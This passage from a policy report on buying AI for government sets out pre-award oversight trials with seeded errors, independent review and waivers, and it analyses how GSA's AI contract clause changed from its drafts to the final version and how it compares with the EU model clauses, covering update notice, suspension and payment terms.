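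Some organisations have begun using the original scale. The Pentagon adopted the standard in August 2025, but the Department of Defense's announcement, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), sets no minimum level for contracts. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* reports that an engineer has applied the scale to four Army software programmes for field artillery, and that the Federal Aviation Administration is deciding how to use it. Neither account compares systems developed with and without the scale, so it is unclear how much difference the scale makes.

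### The IEEE standard on buying AI

In May 2025, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 3119-2025, a 177-page standard that describes a process for managing risk when buying AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract (IEEE, 2025). IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* argues that traditional government procurement no longer suits AI.

A buyer without a procedure could start with the standard and add its own error rates and trial. The evidence of use so far is mostly about training. IEEE offers a course based on the standard and quotes a participant who found it a good foundation, but that does not show whether the process leads to better purchases.

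### Who can stop the award

The team that wants the system has a deadline and has spent months on the purchase, so it is badly placed to decide whether a near miss in the trial matters. MANPRINT's independent assessors could only inform such decisions, according to the U.S. Army's *The MANPRINT Assessment*.

A pre-award review would give an independent reviewer the power to stop the contract. The reviewer should not report to the programme manager, and only the agency head should be able to overrule the reviewer, and only in writing. The reviewer should see the raw results and check that the trial followed the published plan, that the winner met both error rates and that the agency has paid for the overseers.

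The reviewer cannot reject a bidder for failing a criterion that was not in the solicitation. They may also become too cautious, since people are more likely to blame them for approving a harmful system than for blocking a useful one. Requiring them to decide within, say, 10 working days and give written reasons would help prevent both improper rejections and excessive caution.

Agencies may not seek approval even when a rule requires it. White House budget office guidance required chief information officers to review and approve federal IT purchases. GAO's *Information Technology* (2018) examined 96 randomly selected contracts at 10 agencies and found that only 11 had this approval. The other 85 had a total possible value of about $23.8 billion. Many purchases never reached the reviewers because agencies had not recognised them as IT. GAO found 31,493 such contracts across 22 agencies.

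Some agencies then made approval harder to avoid. The Department of Agriculture told its contracting officers not to issue an IT solicitation until the chief information officer's staff had issued an approval number. The State Department required approval through its purchasing software for IT costing more than $10,000. An agency could do the same for AI by preventing contracting officers from signing a contract without an approval number from the reviewer. Written policy alone was less effective at the Treasury, which issued a rule in 2019 but by February 2024 had not shown GAO that the reviews were taking place.

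Reviewers also need enough staff. The Pentagon's independent test office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in May 2025. After that month's staff cuts, 90 came off the list, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some had ended or merged with others, but in other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer needed. GAO (2026) found that the cuts limited how broadly and deeply the office could oversee programmes. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted its access to test data for about two months.

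### Waivers

Emergencies sometimes justify using a system before it has passed. After a flood, for example, an agency may need help sorting thousands of claims within days. If waivers are easy to get, however, the review soon becomes optional. Each one should be in writing and state:

- which requirement the agency is waiving and why it cannot wait;
- who approved the waiver, which should not be the programme's manager;
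- what will protect people in the meantime, such as a second reviewer for every refusal;
- the date on which the waiver ends.

When a waiver expires, the agency should stop using the system unless it has passed the waived test. If the waiver renews automatically, nobody has much reason to finish the test.

### Proof that the buyer has paid for the overseers

The supplier cannot make oversight work if the buyer does not staff it. The Navy calculated how many sailors its ships needed and then did not fill all the posts. Before award, the benefits office should show the reviewer an approved budget for its 24 staff, their job descriptions and their training dates.

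Training 24 people for three days each takes 72 working days, and the office has to plan who will handle their cases during that time. It must also complete the training before the system goes into use.

If the office can afford only 12 people, about 10 will be on duty each day, and they can review 600 cases. The reviewer could then approve the system for half the caseload, if the solicitation allows a smaller contract, or block the award until the office finds the money. Approving it for all 1,200 cases would halve the review time for each case, so the trial results would no longer apply.

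### Cost, delay, small bidders and expertise

For the benefits office, testing three bidders with 2,500 cases each would take about 125 working days of reviewers' time, worth about $40,000. Paying each finalist $50,000 would bring the trial's total to $190,000, not counting the cost of preparing cases and hiring specialists. That is about 2 percent of the roughly $10 million the office will spend on the system and its overseers over five years. A trial at that price would make no sense for a tool that drafts internal emails and costs $7,200 a year.

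Delay is a more serious objection, because another approval could slow purchases that can already take two years. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) promises to use existing IT processes for AI "instead of creating new layers of approvals". The review could be part of the existing IT approval, as long as that approval actually happens. The office can prepare its test cases while suppliers write their bids, then test only the finalists. With 20 reviewers, the trial would take just over six working days, plus training.

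Paying finalists a fee would help small bidders, who may not be able to afford weeks of unpaid testing. Suppliers that lack the test mode for planting errors would have to pay to add it, so the buyer should announce this requirement during market research. A trial can also help a small company with a good product, because a famous name and a large team of bid writers matter less.

The shortage of expertise is the hardest problem to solve. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed had trouble getting access to specialists such as data scientists. Agencies also struggle with early testing because AI systems vary so much, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. A central team could lend testers to agencies and keep a library of test plans. The General Services Administration (GSA) is supposed to run an online collection of tools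 and advice on buying AI. But four agencies, including GSA itself, told GAO they were not prepared to contribute what they had learned, because their policies did not require them to collect it. All four agreed to change this.

Until more specialists are available, agencies should save the full procedure for the systems that can do most harm:

| | Low risk: drafts internal emails | Medium risk: suggests which claims to handle first | High risk: recommends stopping payments |
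|---|---|---|---|
| Test before award | Demonstration and checklist | About 15 staff try realistic tasks to find design faults | Full trial with at least 100 seeded errors |
| Who can block the award | Contracting officer | Specialist outside the buying team | Independent reviewer, whom only the agency head can overrule |
| Proof of staffing | Manager's confirmation | Named overseers and training dates | Approved budget, named overseers and training dates |
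| Longest waiver | Not needed | Six months | 90 days, with the reasons published |

These figures are suggestions, and an agency should adjust them as it learns from its own trials. It should base the risk level on how much harm a wrong decision could do and how easily staff could reverse it, not on the contract price. A tool that only sorts claims can still be high risk if the people at the back of the queue cannot pay their rent while they wait. The independent reviewer should confirm the risk level before the agency publishes the solicitation, because the buying team has a reason to choose a lower one.

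## Contract terms that keep oversight enforceable

A trial before the contract is awarded measures how well people supervise one version of a system. The supplier may replace that version within months, and the contract determines what the buyer can do then.

### What to agree before signing

A buyer that wants a new right after award usually has to give something for it. GSA's contracting officers, for example, may add new clauses to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return, according to Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Before signing, the buyer therefore needs to secure:

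- the functions and records that its overseers will use;
- notice of changes to the model, and time to test a new version beside the old one;
- a test mode for seeded errors that lasts as long as the contract;
- the right to keep, restore or suspend a version;
- payment and termination terms that apply if the system fails a repeated test;
- flow-down of these duties to any subcontractor whose help the main contractor needs to meet them.

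GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is the most prominent recent attempt to write such terms for many purchases at once. GSA published a draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued a final version that took effect on 19 October. The clause is mainly about protecting government data, but it also covers human oversight.

### The March draft

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasons in steps, retrieves information or acts as an agent had to summarise what it did between input and output. At a minimum, the agency would receive:

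- a summary of the system's intermediate actions and decision points;
- any decision to send the request to a particular model, with the reason;
- the method the system used to find information, with links to its sources and relevant excerpts.

All three items concern traceability. The draft did not define intervention or mention holding, overriding or reversing an output, so a supplier and an agency could disagree about what the supplier had to build.

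The source links would have helped overseers like the clerks in the earlier fraud-detection example, who see a risk score but not the records behind it. Even with the links, those clerks would not have had enough time to read the records. The draft required the product to have certain capabilities, but it did not require anyone to test whether overseers using them caught errors.

The disclosure deadline was also too late. Contractors had until 30 days after award to disclose which AI systems they were using, unless the contracting officer asked earlier, so an agency could have compared bids without knowing which model was behind each one. An officer can avoid this by asking for the disclosure in the solicitation.

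### Why integrators objected

Many contractors build their products on another company's model, and the March draft made the contractor responsible for that company's compliance. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that the contractor would have had to secure the government's rights from every AI provider it used, however far down the supply chain.

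Suppose a small integrator builds a benefits tool on a large developer's hosted model. The integrator can record what it sends to the model, which claim records it retrieves and the answer it receives, but it cannot record steps inside the developer's service unless the developer reveals them. The developer may consider those steps a trade secret, and it has little reason to make an exception for a small customer. If the contract requires a record of those steps, the integrator must either not bid or promise something it cannot deliver.

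The June draft covered only large language models (LLMs) that process government data. It replaced the single "service provider" category with four roles, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties still had to flow down the whole supply chain, including to companies that might not be party to the main contract.

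BSA, a software trade association, told GSA that LLM service providers would probably be unable to comply unless they built and ran a custom system for the government. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the flow-down to developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, so they may not know a contractor is using their model.

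GSA accepted much of this criticism. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the flow-down now applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause but need only use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It can use its subcontract terms, subcontractors' attestations and a record of its own checks to demonstrate compliance, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

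Applying contract terms only to companies that handle the agency's data works better for confidentiality than for oversight. If an integrator runs its own copy of a model, the developer may never handle that data, but the developer's design still limits what overseers can learn about the model's steps.

An agency can deal with this without compelling the developer to do anything. Before awarding the contract, it can require each bidder to demonstrate the records that overseers need. A bidder that cannot get them from one developer can choose another model, or design a review screen that relies on the claimant's documents instead of the model's account of its reasoning.

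### What survived in the final clause

The main changes across the three versions were:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI in general | LLMs that process government data | LLMs that are a material feature of the purchase and handle government data |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Duties depend on four roles | Duties flow down to subcontractors that handle government data |
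| Suspension | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no stated cap | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

Much of the March list on traceability remains. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), contractors must supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, the models it chose, the sources it used and access by human reviewers. Agencies must be able to get this summary through a documented software interface, with an audit trail for administrators.

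Two qualifications weaken this duty. It applies only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions, so a supplier whose product records less has less to provide. And if a required capability does not exist at award, the contractor may provide an interim means while it makes its best efforts to develop the required one. An agency could therefore start using a system before its overseers have the records they need. To prevent this, the agency should list the records in its own requirements and make them part of the acceptance test. It should also specify the stop and override functions, since Zava's account of the clause includes neither.

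The final clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This warning is useful because an overseer could easily mistake a fluent summary for a record of how the model reached its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) also notes that researchers poorly understand how well models' explanations of themselves match their true reasoning, but it found that such explanations help people predict what a model will do. A summary may therefore help overseers even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's reasoning. The buyer can test whether overseers catch more errors with the summary than without it.

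The narrower scope may matter more than the changes to the oversight paragraph. The final clause would not cover many tools that score benefit claims or job applicants, because they use conventional statistical models rather than LLMs. Agencies buying these tools have to write their own terms.

The debate over the clause was mostly about subjects other than human oversight. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), supporters and critics of the final version mainly discuss government data and political bias. Alston & Bird do list human oversight, together with incident reporting, as one of six main topics at GSA's July listening session.

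GSA issued the final version as a class deviation, which lets it use the clause before formal rulemaking. The clause could still change during that process, so an agency should put the terms it needs into its own contract.

### How the European clauses compare

The European Commission's model clauses for high-risk AI, updated in 2025, come closer to a full set of oversight terms because they follow the AI Act. They are voluntary, whereas GSA's contracting officers must use GSA's clause in new contracts that it covers.

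| | GSA's final clause | EU model clauses | What a buyer should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Summaries of the steps the system records | Measures based on Article 14, including a stop function | Minimum catch rate and maximum rate of wrong overturns |
| Logs | Audit trail through a documented interface | Supplier keeps logs and hands them over at the end; real-time access is optional | Access throughout the contract |
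| Training | Guidance where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the system | Instructions for use | Practice on seeded errors, repeated after major updates |
| Tests and audit | Government can run automated tests on the live system | Supplier tests against agreed thresholds before delivery and cooperates with audits | Tests of overseers before delivery and during use |

The two approaches to testing complement each other. Under the European clauses, the buyer can agree a threshold with the supplier and hold the supplier to it before delivery, but a later update may make the test result out of date. GSA's clause lets an agency test at any time, but the agency must set its own pass mark. A good contract would use the same test and thresholds before and after delivery.

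The testing right in Canada's federal directive is a simpler minimum, but each department has to write it into its contracts. Without a test mode or suitable logs, a department that used this right would learn little about its overseers.

### When the supplier updates the model

A new version can invalidate the trial even if it is as accurate as the old one. Suppose the old and new versions of the benefits tool each make 100 errors in the same 2,500 cases, but 60 of the new version's errors are in cases the old version got right. Caseworkers have learned to double-check when the tool flags a seasonal worker's irregular pay. If the new version handles seasonal pay well but miscounts foster-care payments, they may miss most of its errors.

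For planned replacements, GSA's change control terms require the contractor to make reasonable efforts to provide access to the new model, and the documentation, while the old model is still running. The evaluation period is at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

That is enough time for the benefits office to repeat its trial if it has the test cases ready. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so two of the 20 reviewers on duty would have to spend the whole period on the trial's 2,500 cases. A 15-day period would require four. The office would need other people to review 120 live cases a day during a 30-day period, or 240 a day during a 15-day period, and should budget for this before awarding the contract. It should also rotate the trial work so that most reviewers take part.

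The office does not need a full trial for every minor update. It can first run a fixed set of old cases through both versions without reviewers. If almost all the recommendations and supporting evidence are the same, a small trial may be enough. If the error rate rises, errors occur in different kinds of cases, or the review screen changes, the office should repeat the full trial with cases the reviewers have not seen.

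GSA's clause supports the first of these steps. The government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. The March draft was firmer and required contractors to provide them. But automated benchmarks measure only the system's errors. The agency needs the test mode to measure how many of those errors people catch, so the contract has to mention that mode separately.

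The benchmark cases also need protection, because the supplier of a hosted model receives every case the agency runs. The March draft classed benchmarks as government data, which contractors could not use to train models. ACT (2026), a trade association for app companies, asked instead for benchmarks to be disclosed when the parties sign the contract. The buyer can meet much of that request by disclosing the method and pass marks but keeping the cases secret.

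### Changes without warning

GSA's final clause requires the contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. Suppliers sometimes discover only after release that a change has made a model worse, so the seven days may start long after the change took effect.

Suppose an update raises the benefits tool's error rate from 4 to 6 percent, and the supplier notices the same day but waits the full week to report it. In those five working days, the tool will make 6,000 recommendations and about 120 more errors than it would have made without the update.

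The supplier also has to decide whether a change is material. A buyer can make this decision less subjective by listing the changes that always require notice, such as a new model version, new system instructions or a different source of records. It can also set a numerical threshold, such as requiring notice of any update that changes more than 1 percent of recommendations on an agreed set of cases. The supplier should give notice before making these changes, except for urgent security fixes. After an urgent fix, the office could double its audit sample until it has repeated the test.

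Integrators may have little control over when a model is retired. If another company retires the underlying model, GSA's clause requires the contractor only to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November, 61 days later. An agency with a five-year contract could face several such deadlines.

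### Keeping, restoring or suspending a version

A right to keep the tested version is useful only if someone can still run it. Before award, a bidder should show how long the model's developer has promised to support that version. If the developer has promised only two months' notice before withdrawing it, the bidder cannot honestly offer the same version for five years. An open-weight model gives the buyer more control, because the contractor or agency can keep running its own copy after the developer stops supporting it. Whoever runs the copy must pay for the computing and fix any security problems.

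If a version cannot last for the whole contract, the buyer can require the supplier to keep it available for, say, 90 days after an update. If caseworkers fail the test with the new version, the office can return to the old one while the supplier fixes the new one. This contract term is based on Vought's suggestion that suppliers restore the previous version when a new one fails.

The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of an LLM "at any time". This is stronger than the March and June wording, which allowed suspension until performance issues were resolved. An official who suspects a problem no longer has to prove it before stopping the system. But suspension works only if the agency can manage without the tool. If the benefits office cannot process claims by hand, its managers will be reluctant to suspend even a system they distrust. The contract should also state whether the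 agency keeps paying during a suspension, because having to pay the full subscription is another reason to leave the tool running.

### Linking payment to the test

The supplier has a stronger reason to protect oversight if some of its payment depends on the results. The benefits office pays its chosen supplier $500,000 a year. It could hold back 20 percent, or $100,000, and release $25,000 for each quarter in which reviewers meet both error-rate targets.

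Small quarterly tests will sometimes fail a good system by chance. If reviewers catch 85 percent of errors on average, and each test contains 50 seeded errors with a pass mark of 80 percent, they will fail about 12 percent of tests. If the office withholds money only after two failures in a row, the chance of wrongly penalising the supplier in any pair of consecutive tests drops to about 1.4 percent. If the average catch rate has fallen to 70 percent, reviewers will fail both tests about 85 percent of the time. These figures assume that the judgements are independent, so the office should again use many reviewers.

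The supplier should not lose money because the office has hired inexperienced staff or raised the caseload. While both versions of the system are available, the office can find the cause of a drop in caught errors by giving comparable groups of reviewers similar cases on each version. If reviewers catch 85 percent of errors with the old version and 70 percent with the new one, the update is probably responsible. If they catch 70 percent with both, the office should look at its staffing and training.

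After a failed test, the supplier should have a fixed period to correct the system before the office can terminate the contract for cause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA's June draft added a requirement for notice and an opportunity to correct the problem. That is fair to suppliers, but claimants should not bear the extra errors in the meantime, so the office should return to the old version or suspend the tool until the new one passes.

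Decommissioning terms determine who pays to retire an AI system when attempts to correct it fail. Under the March terms, the contractor was liable for these costs only if the agency terminated the contract because the contractor had breached GSA's "unbiased AI principles", which covered truthfulness and political neutrality, so failing to support human oversight did not trigger this liability. Buyers should therefore make a failed oversight test grounds for terminating the contract and recovering decommissioning costs.

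The 25 percent cap in the final clause also affects how an agency should structure its order. If the benefits office places one five-year order for $2.5 million and terminates it, it can recover up to $625,000. If it places a separate $500,000 order each year instead, it can recover at most $125,000 for terminating one of them. Annual orders make it easier to leave, but the office carries more of the cost of replacing the tool. It can offset this by negotiating a higher cap or requiring the supplier to help transfer data and train staff on the replacement.

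Before closing the contract, the office also needs to copy its logs and test records. GSA's final clause requires contractors to delete government data, including backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. A claimant might appeal a suspended payment months later, and by then the supplier may have deleted the evidence of how the caseworker reached the decision.

### Bargaining with large suppliers

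A benefits office spending $500,000 a year has little influence over a company with billions in revenue. If the office refuses the supplier's standard terms, the supplier can sell to someone else. Even the federal government met resistance, with Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that had major objections to GSA's June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

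GSA made several concessions that affect oversight, replacing firm duties with "best efforts" and letting suppliers deliver some capabilities after award. But it kept the right to run its own tests and strengthened the right to suspend. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. A single agency would probably have had trouble getting all of these terms from a large supplier.

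Joint purchasing gives smaller buyers some of the same influence. GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which many agencies order, in November. It also negotiates government-wide deals under its OneGov programme. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes one that gives agencies significant discounts on software licences and pilots until September 2028. Besides lower prices, negotiators could use such deals to obtain a test mode, longer notice of updates and support for older versions. Cities and states could do the same by buying together.

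Shared terms can also make bidding easier for small suppliers, who can build one test mode and one set of logs for many customers. But everyone may end up accepting terms that suit the largest suppliers. A joint contract should therefore set minimum terms and let each agency add stricter ones for decisions that can do serious harm. The March draft let agencies and contractors revise certain paragraphs for individual orders, but not the human oversight paragraph.

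A buyer without partners still has some influence before it awards the contract. It can publish its essential terms during market research, refuse bids that do not accept them and keep at least two finalists until the winner has agreed to them in writing. It can also avoid depending on one supplier by keeping its test cases, logs and review procedures in a form that works with another product. If no supplier will accept the terms needed for decisions about stopping payments, the buyer can still use the tool for work where staff can easily reverse a mistake.
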